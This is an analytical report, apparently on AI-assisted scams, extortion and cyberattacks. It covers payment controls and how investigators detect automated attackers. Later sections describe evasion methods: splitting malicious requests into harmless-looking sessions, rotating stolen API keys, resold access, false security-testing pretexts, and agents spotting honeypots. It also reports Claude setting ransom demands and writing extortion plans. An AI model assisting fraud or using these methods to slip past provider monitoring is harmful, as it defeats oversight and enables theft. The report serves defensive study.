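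Even the real people wrote little themselves. A smaller AI model suggested three replies to each message, and the worker tapped one. The studio paid workers for each message, video call and follow, and let them withdraw their earnings once they passed a low minimum. Anthropic has not published the rates. The studio could pay for a real person's face one call at a time, while AI kept the other conversations going at all hours.

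The studio's choice doesn't prove that software couldn't have handled the calls. At least three quarters of the 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI reported using synthetic faces or voices, for instance to swap faces in short "verification" calls. South China Morning Post's *Fake Dubai prince scam* (2026) reports that romance scammers used real-time face-swapping to pose as Prince Hamdan bin Mohammed of Dubai. Open Measures' *‘Yahoo Boys’ Telegram Channels Adopt AI Tools and New Tactics* found scammers discussing face-swapping and voice cloning, but such talk is weak evidence that the tools worked for them.

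With a face swap, the criminals no longer need a person who looks like the photographs, but somebody still has to sit in front of the camera and talk. There is no clear evidence in any of these cases that an AI agent held a live video call by itself. When GTG-15001 had no worker available, its software used a pre-recorded "video" instead.

Scammers can also hire people to appear on video calls with victims. The trade calls these people "models" or even "AI models", though they are human. Frank on Fraud's *Scam Models For Solo Pig Butchering Operators Available*, a post on a fraud-industry blog, reports that some models have asked scam bosses for as much as $6,000 a month. It also describes a Chinese-language Telegram channel where scammers who work alone can hire women for video calls, a service that used to go mainly to scam compounds.

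These models are easier to observe than most people in a fraud because they have to advertise for work. Frank on Fraud's *The AI Model That Scammed My Mom Wants A New Job* describes a Telegram channel where hundreds of men and women posted videos of themselves to get hired. The blogger recognised one woman from an attempt to scam his mother two months earlier. An investigator could match models to scams on many other victims in the same way, but a syndicate that lost one model could soon hire another from the hundreds on the channel.

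### Asking for money

In "Date Bait", a person took over as the payments grew. Once a target trusted the receptionist persona, it passed him to a "mentor". The mentor used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to complete paid "missions", each more expensive than the last. The scammers estimated how much they could take from each target in a final payment, which they called the "kill", and had ChatGPT put the figures into daily reports.

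This resembles the handover that insiders described to Gressel and colleagues, although the "Date Bait" mentors relied on AI for their wording. The scammers' own messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

GTG-15001 didn't need such a specialist. Messages and matches used up a user's quota, and the user bought more with in-app coins. Nobody had to judge how much each user could afford or talk them out of their doubts about a large transfer. Automation is easier when each payment is small and every user sees the same price. A syndicate trying to take $100,000 from one person after months of work has much more to lose from a clumsy message, which probably explains why insiders wanted their best people at that point. The victim still has to agree to pay in both kinds of scheme.

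### Why compounds still hire people to chat

There is little sign that the compounds are shrinking, though they might be expected to if AI can do the chatting. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (Wu, 2026) describes a site of about 80 hectares that Thailand's military showed to journalists in April. ABC News reports that satellite images show at least 25 new compounds deep inside Myanmar since a crackdown in autumn 2025. The new buildings suggest that the syndicates still expect to house a workforce, although they don't reveal what the people inside do.

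Some of those workers are certainly there to chat. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based around the Cambodian city of Poipet, that advertised "chatter" jobs with flights, meals and visas included. Its members kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some of their conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. US officials seized a separate Telegram recruitment channel with more than 6,000 followers that, according to Fox News, drew people to Cambodia with false offers of well-paid work.

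Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main reason for still using people. In 2024 and 2025, trafficked labour was cheaper than paying an AI provider for each message. The researchers expected that to change as AI prices fell and raids made large compounds riskier. The GTG-15001 case suggests that automated chat already paid for itself in at least one business by April 2026, though the studio bought its AI access through resellers and its costs are unknown.

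AI can also make it more profitable to keep the workers. A worker who uses AI to hold 100 conversations in languages they don't speak brings in more victims than one who can manage a dozen in their own. C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026), an investigation by a Washington security nonprofit, found that little-known companies had built ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude into software for scam operations. A compound can buy this software without replacing its staff or managers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly found that criminals were adding AI to their existing routines rather than designing new ones around it.

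The chat workers are therefore a poor chokepoint, even though there are thousands of them. A syndicate that loses some can recruit more or hand their conversations to AI. Many are also captives and can't choose to stop.

### Identity checks

Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and online marketplaces also check that a real person is present when they ask a new customer for an identity document and perhaps a selfie or a live face scan. These checks have an advantage over a romantic video call because the company sees every attempt and can refuse to open the account.

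GTG-50020, the criminal operation that attacked AI companies in 2026, had automated much of this. Its bots signed up for accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, other software completed the identity checks, and the operator stored the verified accounts for later use. The case shows that automated sign-up can work, but not how reliably, because Anthropic has not published the number of accounts or the share of attempts that failed.

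The same operator also tricked real people into passing identity checks on the operator's behalf. Victims visited a fake verification site and completed a genuine identity check through it, while the operator captured their documents and the verified session. The check correctly found a live person with a valid document, but it could not detect that someone else would use the result.

Other evidence supports this but is thinner. Kroll's *The Fraud Angle* cites a 2025 bulletin in which the UK's National Crime Agency said criminals were increasingly using deepfake selfies and cloned voices against biometric checks. An advertisement in Frank on Fraud's *Beautiful Scammers For Hire. Will Travel Too* offered models for identity verification as well as for calls. Better detection of fake faces would help against the deepfakes but not against schemes that use hired models or tricked victims, whose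 faces are real.

### Whether asking for a live call still protects anyone

The live call does badly on the first two tests of a chokepoint, how many frauds pass through it and how often defenders can see it. Gressel and colleagues describe video calls as rare in romance-baiting, even though the tools for faking them are common. Some frauds may not need a live call at all. In "False Witness", another operation in OpenAI's February report, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams. They used fake bar association cards and private messages to look credible, then asked for fees in advance. Calls that do take place are usually private, so the victim may be the only possible defender who sees them.

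A call can still help that victim, mainly if the other person avoids it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 people someone meets online are scammers, and that 95% of the honest ones will agree to a call. If scammers can manage a convincing call 20% of the time, then 4 scammers and 76 honest people pass, so 5% of those who pass are scammers. If scammers can manage it 75% of the time, 15 of them pass and the share rises to 16%, only slightly below the original 20%.

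Refusing a call is more informative, since scammers make up 16 of the 20 people who refuse in the first case and 5 of the 9 in the second. Security Boulevard's *AI is Supercharging Romance Scams with Deepfakes and Bots* (2026) still lists avoidance of voice and video calls among the clues that made people suspect a bot or a fake profile. A user who insisted on a call would have exposed GTG-15001's AI personas in this way, unless the studio used a worker or a recording.

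The protection a call gives also depends on the sum at stake. At $6,000 a month and an assumed 160 hours of work, a hired model costs $37.50 an hour, or about $6 for a ten-minute call. That is negligible for a syndicate hoping to take tens of thousands of dollars, but it could wipe out the profit from a victim who only buys a few coins. Insisting on a call should therefore work best against cheap, highly automated schemes and worst against the investment scams that do the most damage to each victim.

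Even a video call with a real, unaltered face doesn't show that the investment is real, because criminals can hire a model to appear on the call. Security Boulevard reports stricter advice from security professionals, who say not to send money to anyone you haven't met in person and to distrust promises of big investment returns. Meeting in person is harder to fake and demands more of the criminal, though at least one of the advertisements for hired models offered that as well. The warning about returns is more reliable, since a victim can follow it without working out whether the person on the screen is real.

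## Decisions about payment and moving the money

AI can find victims, write to them and break into their networks, but an extortionist or fraudster earns nothing until somebody pays and the money reaches an account they can use. The best measurements of how defenders can interfere at this stage come from research on email spam that long predates AI agents.

### The banks behind spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam sales from the advertisement to the bank. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and picked out those selling medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software. Most of these shops belonged to "affiliate programs", which ran the sales and paid spammers a commission. The researchers identified each shop's program and placed more than 100 orders.

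They placed the orders because a card payment reveals the seller's bank. The customer's bank sends the money through Visa or Mastercard to an acquiring bank, where the seller has a merchant account. The researchers obtained transaction details for 76 purchases and found only 13 acquiring banks. Three of these banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised them. (The researchers couldn't see sales figures, and they assumed that shops in the same program used the same bank, which their purchases largely confirmed.)

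Other parts of the business were concentrated too. A single company had registered almost 40% of the web domains. But a spammer could buy another domain for less than a dollar, whereas a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange and required a bank willing to accept a risky customer. During the four months that the researchers continued ordering, many sellers changed banks, but only one of the banks they moved to was new to the list.

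Brand owners soon put the idea into practice by making test purchases and complaining to the card networks, which told the acquiring banks to act. *Internet Payment Blockades* (Bridy, 2015) describes this as private enforcement, which brand and copyright owners obtained through a voluntary agreement after failing to get a binding law.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 affiliate programs for two years to find out whether complaints about their merchant accounts worked. An account usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers then recorded what happened when they next tried to buy from the same program, and compared this with accounts that had gone out of use without a complaint.

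| Next purchase | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints made sellers change banks, but online pharmacies were no more likely to lose card payments altogether. Software sellers were about twice as likely to lose them after complaints, though the 38% rate represents only 6 of 16 accounts. McCoy and colleagues thought the software campaign succeeded because a manufacturer had targeted every seller and each new account they opened. In late 2011, a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the programs for selling pirated software had closed. The complaints against pharmacies were less thorough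 and the pharmacies were richer, but changing banks still cost them money. Banks typically held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who lost an account could forfeit over $1 million.

The sellers adapted by trying to identify investigators. Fourteen pharmacy programs phoned customers to confirm their orders, and some asked for a scan of a driving licence or a prescription. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* later described payment processors that filtered out suspected test purchases and shared blacklists. These checks made investigations more expensive but probably also put off some real customers.

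The spam shops depended on Visa and Mastercard because their customers expected to pay by card. Victims usually pay a ransom or put money into a fake investment by bank transfer or cryptocurrency, so there is no acquiring bank to complain about.

### From a ransom demand to spendable money

Attackers have already used AI for the first step of extortion, setting the demand. In the 2025 case GTG-2002, Claude analysed victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to ask for. Anthropic found ransom notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours and penalties for delay. Claude also wrote "profit plans" that compared ways of making money from the same data, such as blackmailing the organisation, selling the records or threatening individual donors.

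The criminal still had to choose a plan, and each victim had to decide whether to pay. The notes gave each victim a separate email address, but Anthropic did not report who answered the victims' emails or whether anyone paid. AI could probably handle much of the negotiation, since it already manages long conversations in romance scams. An extortionist might still want to approve any discount personally, because one bad concession could lose more money than the rest of the attack cost.

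A victim of data theft has little assurance that paying will help, because the thief can keep a copy. Criminals can increase the pressure to pay by publishing some of the stolen data, as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did on a public website after one breach. One attacker in that group claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two victims' bug-bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting security flaws. If that is true, the companies chose to pay, but presumably thought they were rewarding an honest researcher.

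Fraud victims often send the money themselves by bank transfer. Fintech News Singapore reported that this happened in nearly four in five scam cases in Singapore in the first half of 2025. The receiving account may belong to a money mule, a person who receives or moves stolen money for someone else. The first mule often sends the money to a second, which makes it harder for banks to trace.

Banks and police can see the mules, who are a human part of the scheme. In *Police investigate 255 scammers and money mules in islandwide enforcement operation* (2026), the Singapore Police Force warned that people involved in mule offences could lose access to banking services and mobile phone lines, in some cases while still under investigation. These restrictions make it harder for criminals to use the same mule again, although they can recruit another. Criminals may also need fewer mules if software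 can open accounts, as GTG-50020's bots did on exchanges and marketplaces. But banks can still freeze accounts that bots open, so criminals who rely on bots have to keep opening new accounts.

Cryptocurrency lets the criminal avoid some of these accounts. A ransom in Bitcoin can go straight to the criminal's wallet, and software can move it through many other wallets without anyone approving each transfer. Somebody usually has to use an exchange to buy the currency at the start and to turn it into ordinary money at the end. According to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026), cryptocurrency made up about 20% of the country's scam losses in 2025, so most of the money victims lost was still in other forms.

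### Making banks share the loss

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks a victim into sending them money. British consumers lost £460 million to it in 2023. Since October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. This gives both firms a reason to stop the payment, although a refund doesn't take the money back from the criminal.

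Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, found that firms had responded by improving their monitoring, delaying risky payments and looking harder for mule accounts. Some had specialist staff who talked to customers to "break the spell" before the money left.

The value of APP fraud was about 21% lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023, a drop of £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%. Frontier took this as a sign that the rule was working, because the worst firms had the most to lose. That is plausible, but firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next anyway. There was also no comparison group, since the rule applied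 to every firm at once.

By contrast, UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, reported that APP fraud increased by 19% in 2025. It counts a fraud when the bank closes the claim, and includes business and international payments. Frontier counted frauds by the date of payment and, to compare periods fairly, included only those that victims reported within six months. Both figures could therefore be right. Frontier's result is more convincing for scams that victims discover quickly than for romance and investment fraud, which AI can keep going for months.

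These long frauds give banks more than one chance to step in. UK Finance says victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise what has happened. A bank that persuades a customer to stop after the second payment could prevent most of the loss, if the criminal doesn't move the victim to another payment method.

There are signs that criminals moved some victims to international transfers, which the refund rule excludes. Losses from those transfers rose by £39 million, from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule had caused that entire increase, the net reduction in fraud would be £73 million − £39 million = £34 million a year, less than the £44 million to £56 million a year that firms spent on prevention and administration. Frontier couldn't tell how much of the increase came from criminals switching to international transfers. It also thought that domestic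 fraud would probably have grown without the rule, in which case £73 million understates the benefit.

The rule also doesn't cover payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Fraud through them rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same two years, but it was already growing before the rule, and Frontier's domestic total included much of it.

Banks seldom recover money once it has been sent. Sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims. Refunds help victims, who received £249.6 million in the year to March 2026 (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026), but the criminal has usually been paid by then.

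### Name checks and payment delays

UK banks also check whether the name a customer types matches the name on the receiving account. This can expose someone who pretends to be a tax office or a builder, but it is less useful if the scammer tells the victim to pay a mule by name and invents a reason for paying that person. The largest banking groups introduced the check in 2020, and it already covered about 90% of transactions before Frontier's comparison began, so we can't learn much from the 21% fall about how well the check works.

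Delays and warnings affect honest customers because scams are such a small share of payments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 payments in a million are scams, and that a bank's system holds 70% of the scams and 0.5% of the honest payments. It stops 70 scams but delays about 5,000 honest payments, or about 71 for every scam stopped. A phone call may be a small nuisance to most of those customers, but a delay could be serious for someone completing a house purchase.

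Frontier found that the extra friction fell mainly on riskier payments, such as international transfers and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Use of the UK's main instant payment system kept growing, and there was little evidence of serious harm to honest customers or businesses. However, the total number of payments could easily grow even if the small group whose payments banks often stop had a bad experience.

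### Overriding the victim in Singapore

A warning doesn't help if the victim trusts the scammer more than the bank. Since July 2025, Singapore's police have been able to order banks to restrict a likely victim's accounts and credit. The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025) explains that officers consider, among other things, whether the person has already sent money and is still in contact with the scammer. They can also use information from relatives (Abdul Aziz, 2025), and are supposed to issue an order only as a last resort.

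They have rarely used the power. By 15 February 2026 they had issued 12 orders and lifted one, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). The ministry was answering a member of parliament who also asked about milder restrictions, such as transaction limits, that would spare people from having to apply for each withdrawal. The main drawback of the orders is that adults lose control of their own money when they may be certain they are making a sensible investment.

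Singapore recorded 37,308 scam cases in 2025, 27.6% fewer than in 2024, but a dozen orders can't explain a fall of more than 14,000. About half of that fall came before the law took effect. Cases dropped 26%, from 26,587 in the first half of 2024 to 19,644 in the first half of 2025.

Xinhua's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026) reports that scam cases fell another 14.4% in the first half of 2026, and losses fell from S$500.2 million to S$410.6 million. In its *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*, the Singapore Police Force credited several measures, including the restrictions on mules and orders to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation. These measures all operated at once, so the totals don't show how much each contributed.

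Text-message warnings were a gentler measure and reached many more people. In the first half of 2025, they went to more than 14,200 possible victims whom banks had flagged. Fintech News Singapore reported that the messages helped avert S$145 million in losses, or about S$10,200 per person. That figure depends on a guess about what people would have paid without the warning, but a text message costs almost nothing and leaves the decision with the customer.

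### Payments that no victim knowingly makes

All of these measures assume that somebody is about to make a bad decision and might change their mind. In November 2026, India's national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, warned of AI-assisted attacks in which nobody was in that position. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that attackers altered business records or approval relationships and then let legitimate payment processes send the money. The victims included financial firms and technology companies that supported government-linked payments.

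Suppose an attacker changes the bank account number in a supplier's record. The supplier sends a genuine invoice, the usual manager approves it, and the system pays the attacker. If the bank phones to ask whether the payment is genuine, the manager will honestly say yes. If the attacker has also changed who must approve payments, there may be no independent person to ask.

CERT-In found that the attackers had exploited gaps in how organisations verified and reviewed changes to their records. A human check would therefore be more useful when the record changes than when the invoice arrives. Before the new account details took effect, an employee could phone the supplier on a number the company already had. Honest suppliers who changed banks would wait a little longer for their money.

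Such a check matters more when attacks are fast. In a related campaign against Indian financial firms, CERT-In found that AI agents had cut the time from break-in to final impact from days to a few hours. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) adds that attackers increasingly struck at weekends and on holidays. A review on Monday would be too late to stop a payment sent on Saturday, so a company would need to hold payments to newly changed accounts until someone could check them.

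CERT-In did not say how much was stolen in the altered-record attacks or who was responsible. Another Indian agency described the unauthorised transactions in the wider wave as "multi-crore", meaning at least tens of millions of rupees. Neither the warning nor the press coverage shows whether a person or an AI agent chose the amounts and the receiving accounts. The attackers did not need the victim to decide to pay, but they still needed accounts to receive the money.

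### Where payment controls lose their force

Payment steps seem harder to automate than technical ones, mainly because they need the cooperation of someone the attacker doesn't control. An AI agent can rebuild malware until security products no longer detect it, as GTG-20006's agents did, without such cooperation. But it can't make a bank keep a suspicious account open, and it can only try to persuade a victim to pay. The Indian attacks are a serious exception on the victim's side, and automated account opening may become one on the collecting side.

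Even a step that resists automation may not reduce the number of successful frauds. If banks stop half of all fraudulent payments but AI lets criminals attempt twice as many at little extra cost, the criminals make as much money as before. If each receiving account can handle only a limited number of payments, however, they would need twice as many accounts, so controls on money mules could still limit fraud when warnings to victims no longer did.

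Extortionists can also get round a victim's refusal to pay by selling the data. GTG-50020 sought payment either from its victim or from buyers on criminal forums. A buyer knows what they are paying for and won't ask a bank for a refund. But the seller still has to turn the proceeds into spendable money, so controls on exchanges and money mules may work even when the victim's refusal doesn't.

Payment controls don't stop attackers who aren't trying to collect money, such as the spies of GTG-20006 and GTG-10007 or the hacktivist GTG-50029. For these attackers, the last human decision is what to do with the information, and banks can't stop them.

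## Whether human decisions help investigators detect an attack

Spies and hacktivists don't need to collect a payment, so defenders have to notice them some other way. In the published cases, investigators usually found the attack through something other than the operator's decisions, and worked out afterwards who had decided what. This was true even though a person who approves a break-in has to stop, read and answer, which might seem a good lead.

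### What each observer can see

AI providers have the best view of an operator's decisions. If an operator types "continue" to an agent that runs on a provider's model, the provider can record the message, the files that came with it and the time. Providers can also see preparations that no victim could, because attackers often make their tools before they contact a victim. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, reports that 67.3% of them had used AI to make attack tools such as malware.

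A victim's network records logins, commands and copied files. If an operator approves a step on their own computer, the victim sees at most a gap between two actions. Social media platforms see accounts and posts, and banks see transfers. Both may find a real person, such as the owner of a mule account, but that person may have made no decisions about the attack.

Few organisations have more than one of these views. Google is an exception. Its May 2026 threat report drew on incident response in victims' networks, activity on its Gemini models and its own research. Most others depend on someone else to tell them what they can't see.

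### How investigators found the documented cases

Anthropic says how it found each of the nine influence operations it described in September 2026, though often in only a few words. It found two through outside tips, two through "internal detections" and five through internal investigations.

The French agency's network of fake news sites, GTG-54002, is the only one of the nine for which Anthropic describes a specific warning sign. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. The timing was suspicious because the sites claimed to be unconnected. Investigators then found that about 70 such sites shared one technical deployment, which they traced to a single operator account. Somebody had presumably chosen to cover the conflict, but that choice did not set the sites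 apart from the many real newspapers that covered it too.

GTG-1002 was also detected through the machine's behaviour. According to Anthropic, the operators' false claim to be doing security testing worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The high request rate also suggested automation.

Both tips began with information about people. All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, alerted Anthropic to the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic (GTG-04001) and independently confirmed who was involved. OpenAI's tip about a suspected repeat offender on its own platform led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation (GTG-54004). The Kenyan case comes closest to showing a human decision exposing an operation, since the user had apparently chosen to come back after OpenAI acted against them. But that decision concerned access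 to AI rather than any step in the operation.

Several other discoveries depended on attackers' failure to secure their own servers. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed staging server, and Fagerland found the Cairn hacker through exposed copies of the platform. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) describes a similar case in South Korea, where seven financial institutions disclosed breaches in late September and early October 2026. The security company CrowdStrike recovered configuration files and session histories from the operators' infrastructure and learned from them that the operators had used the ARTEX framework.

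GTG-20006's AI workflows set up servers themselves, so an exposed server may be an AI agent's mistake rather than a human's.

Other slips helped investigators learn who the attackers were, though they may already have detected them. Anthropic banned three Iranian accounts, which it groups as GTG-34001, that were preparing propaganda for state institutions. The operators used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their locations, but repeatedly told Claude where they were, who they worked for and what their jobs were. Some of their documents had an institution's branding in the footer. Anthropic found the accounts through internal investigations and used these disclosures to connect them to the institutions.

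The French-speaking data thief in GTG-50014 was similarly careless, exposing the address of a staging server and several access tokens for Telegram bots. Anthropic does not say that either mistake led to the thief being discovered.

| Case | Published lead | Kind of signal |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Sustained activity on Claude | Machine behaviour |
| GTG-54002 | Near-identical articles within three minutes | Machine behaviour |
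| GTG-04001 | All Eyes on Wagner | Outside tip |
| GTG-54004 | OpenAI | Outside tip |
| exploit_agent | Exposed staging server | Slip in setting up |
| Cairn hacker | Exposed copies of the platform | Slip in setting up |
| GTG-34001 | Internal investigation | Not published |
| GTG-50014 | None given | Not published |

No published account reports that investigators first detected an attack through an approval, a refusal or the choice of a target. Such decisions may still have contributed to Anthropic's internal detections. Anthropic doesn't describe those, and providers have good reason not to tell attackers what they look for.

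An investigation can start when a person types their goal into a prompt. In May 2026, an Anthropic safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Investigators followed up and found a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to AI models. This case was not an attack, but the same kind of filter could catch an intruder who states their aim openly. It would be less likely to catch an operator who plans offline, as GTG-04001's operator did.

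### Whether pauses, hours and changes of plan reveal a person

GTG-1002 kept office hours, which is the best-known sign of people behind an automated attack. Investigators can use such hours as modest evidence of where the operators live. The hours are much less useful for detecting the attack, because millions of legitimate users keep the same ones.

Pauses are ambiguous too. An agent may stop because an operator is reading its findings, but also because a scan is slow, an account has reached its usage limit or the next job isn't due until midnight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of attacks with human approval include a pause of more than two minutes between finding a flaw and using it, compared with 40% of attacks without approval. If the two kinds are equally common, an investigator who guesses "approved" after a long pause and "not approved" otherwise will be right this often:

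accuracy = ½ + ½ × (0.6 − 0.4) = 60%

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Combining several independent clues could be more accurate, but pauses and working hours aren't independent, because both depend on when the operator is at the keyboard.

An intruder's change of direction is weaker evidence of a human operator than it used to be, because AI agents can adapt to what they find, while a simple script follows the same steps regardless. Trent (2026), in *ARTEX at Scale*, summarises CrowdStrike's account of Vapor Panda, a China-linked group that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. An operator directed the agents, which shared what they learned and switched to another path when blocked. A victim who saw the intruder change course could not have told whether the operator or an agent had made the choice. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*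 (2026) similarly describes agents that can reconsider a target when they find signs of a trap.

A change of purpose is probably more revealing than a change of route. GTG-50020's move from hotel booking platforms to AI companies suggests that a person had a new goal. But an investigator would have to connect attacks on both industries to notice the move, and would already know about the attacks by then.

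The closest test of whether defenders can tell human intruders from AI ones used a honeypot, a decoy system set up for attackers to find. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) measured how quickly visitors answered the decoy's prompts. In trials before the decoy went public, AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed several seconds to read, think and type. Most of the automated attacks on the public decoy also had response times under 1.7 seconds.

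Speed therefore distinguished software from people, but not AI agents from ordinary scripts. The researchers relied on prompt injections to tell agents from scripts. These are hidden instructions that an AI might follow and a script would ignore. The researchers called the timing results preliminary. The models also date from 2024, and a newer agent might spend longer thinking or wait on purpose to look human.

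Using response times to find human decisions has a more basic problem. A reply in 1.7 seconds shows that software sent it, but an operator could have approved the whole break-in an hour earlier. *LLM Agent Honeypot* tested who was responding, so its results don't show who was in charge.

*SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI and honeypots, has the same difficulty. It sorts intruders into scripted bots, autonomous AI agents and skilled humans, and argues that each group calls for a different decoy. GTG-1002 doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups, because an agent did the work and a skilled human decided whether it could continue.

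### Decoys that identify the AI

More recent decoys can identify the model behind an attack with surprising accuracy. For *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built fake services that require an AI agent to provide information before it can get what it is looking for. In one, an agent looking for access keys to electrical substations had to name its model, write some text with each request and wait while the service held a connection open.

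Each requirement gives the defender a different clue. The agent may state the model's name. If it doesn't, software compares its writing with samples from known models, which differ in wording, organisation and detail. How long the agent waits and how it handles passwords give clues about its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. For example, some harnesses mask a password before the model sees it, and the agent then tries to log in with the masked version.

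Pasquini and colleagues score a decoy's questions from 0 to 1. A question scores 0 if every kind of attacker answers it the same way, and 1 if their answers never overlap. On the same scale, the two-minute pause in the invented example would score 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A private approval is hard to detect because it may affect only the attack's timing, whereas a form makes the agent produce text that the defender can study.

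On two decoys, the method picked the correct model out of 15 candidates 90% to 92% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. In a separate test, it identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers also told six models to give a false name. This made the names they gave much less reliable, but their writing still helped to identify them.

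Pasquini and colleagues' method could indirectly help investigators find a person supervising the agent, although they did not test whether there was one. If a victim learned which commercial model the attacker had used, it could alert the provider, which might then find the account and read the operator's instructions. That wouldn't work if the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own machine.

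Attackers may also learn to avoid decoys, known as honeypots. In earlier research that Pasquini and colleagues cite, an AI agent recognised common open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed clues to look for, and 19% of the time without the list. *Honeyval* (2026) found that using a language model to run honeypots can partly counter this. These honeypots were harder to recognise than simple rule-based ones, though agents still recognised some, and they kept attacking agents busy about 2.6 times as long.

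### Machine traces in a victim's network

Defenders can also look for traces of automation in their real systems. Google described intrusions with ARTEX and similar frameworks as running at "machine speed". Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* found that they were noisy, with more than 270 commands in an hour, strange strings containing "zz", and leaked "intent IDs", which are apparently labels that ARTEX uses to track its tasks.

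The command rate is the weakest of these clues, because a person with a prepared list could also manage one command every 13 seconds. The leaked labels are much more specific, but they may not last, because anyone can edit open-source software to remove them.

Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* tested a method that doesn't depend on such labels. A canary is a decoy, such as a fake password, that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Tracebit ran ARTEX 59 times in Amazon's cloud, and ARTEX touched a canary every time, usually within five minutes. If ARTEX could avoid the canaries in more than 5% of such runs, the chance of 59 detections in a row would be under 5%. But Tracebit sells these decoys and ran the test itself, and a real attacker may face a very different network. According to Trent, Vapor Panda's agents deliberately avoided computers with monitoring software,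 so they might also avoid suspected canaries.

Legitimate AI agents are less likely to trigger canaries than rules that detect speed or persistence. The security company Sophos found that such agents were setting off its intrusion alarms as they installed software, automated browsers and tried one solution after another, and some of this activity looked just like an attack. As more companies use agents, machine-like behaviour will become weaker evidence of an intruder, but an employee's agent should still have little reason to try a fake administrator password.

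None of these methods requires the defender to know whether a person approved the attack. A canary raises the same alarm whether the intruder is an unsupervised agent, a supervised agent or a person typing commands.

### How AI providers lose sight of attackers

Providers can see decisions that victims can't, but only if they can recognise the attacker's activity on their own service. Stolen API keys make that harder because the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. The hacktivist GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. A scanner searched published software for exposed keys and checked that they worked. Another program rotated between the keys so that the requests blended in with the key owners' traffic.

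Suppose a customer normally makes 50,000 requests a day and an attacker adds 2,000. Traffic rises by 4%, which could also happen on a busy day. If the attacker spreads the same requests over ten such customers, each one's traffic rises by only 0.4%. The amount of traffic is then almost no help in detecting the attack, but the provider may still notice the content, since there is no obvious reason for a shop's customer service bot to write attack code.

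Attackers can steal new keys during an attack. After GTG-50020 stole keys from an AI company, it automatically switched to them and continued attacking that company and others. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks.

Resold access hides the user in a different way. Anthropic found one reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer's project took about an hour. The account's working hours would have shown a mixture of many people's schedules.

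Some buyers don't get the model they paid for. GTG-50021 sold cheap "Claude" access that secretly ran on another model and stole the customers' Anthropic login details. A criminal who used this service could unintentionally give a decoy the wrong model name, so the agent's writing would be better evidence of which model it runs on than its answer.

But resale can also expose activity that a provider would otherwise have missed. Anthropic discovered that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, including almost 300,000 in ten days. One customer, probably affiliated with China's military, thought they were using Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person, but the request reached Anthropic.

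Some operators divide the work into harmless-looking pieces, as GTG-1002's framework and an Iranian malware developer, GTG-30006, both did. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the developer spread the work over many smaller sessions. In the dating-app fraud, GTG-15001, the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation showed that the company was deceiving users for money.

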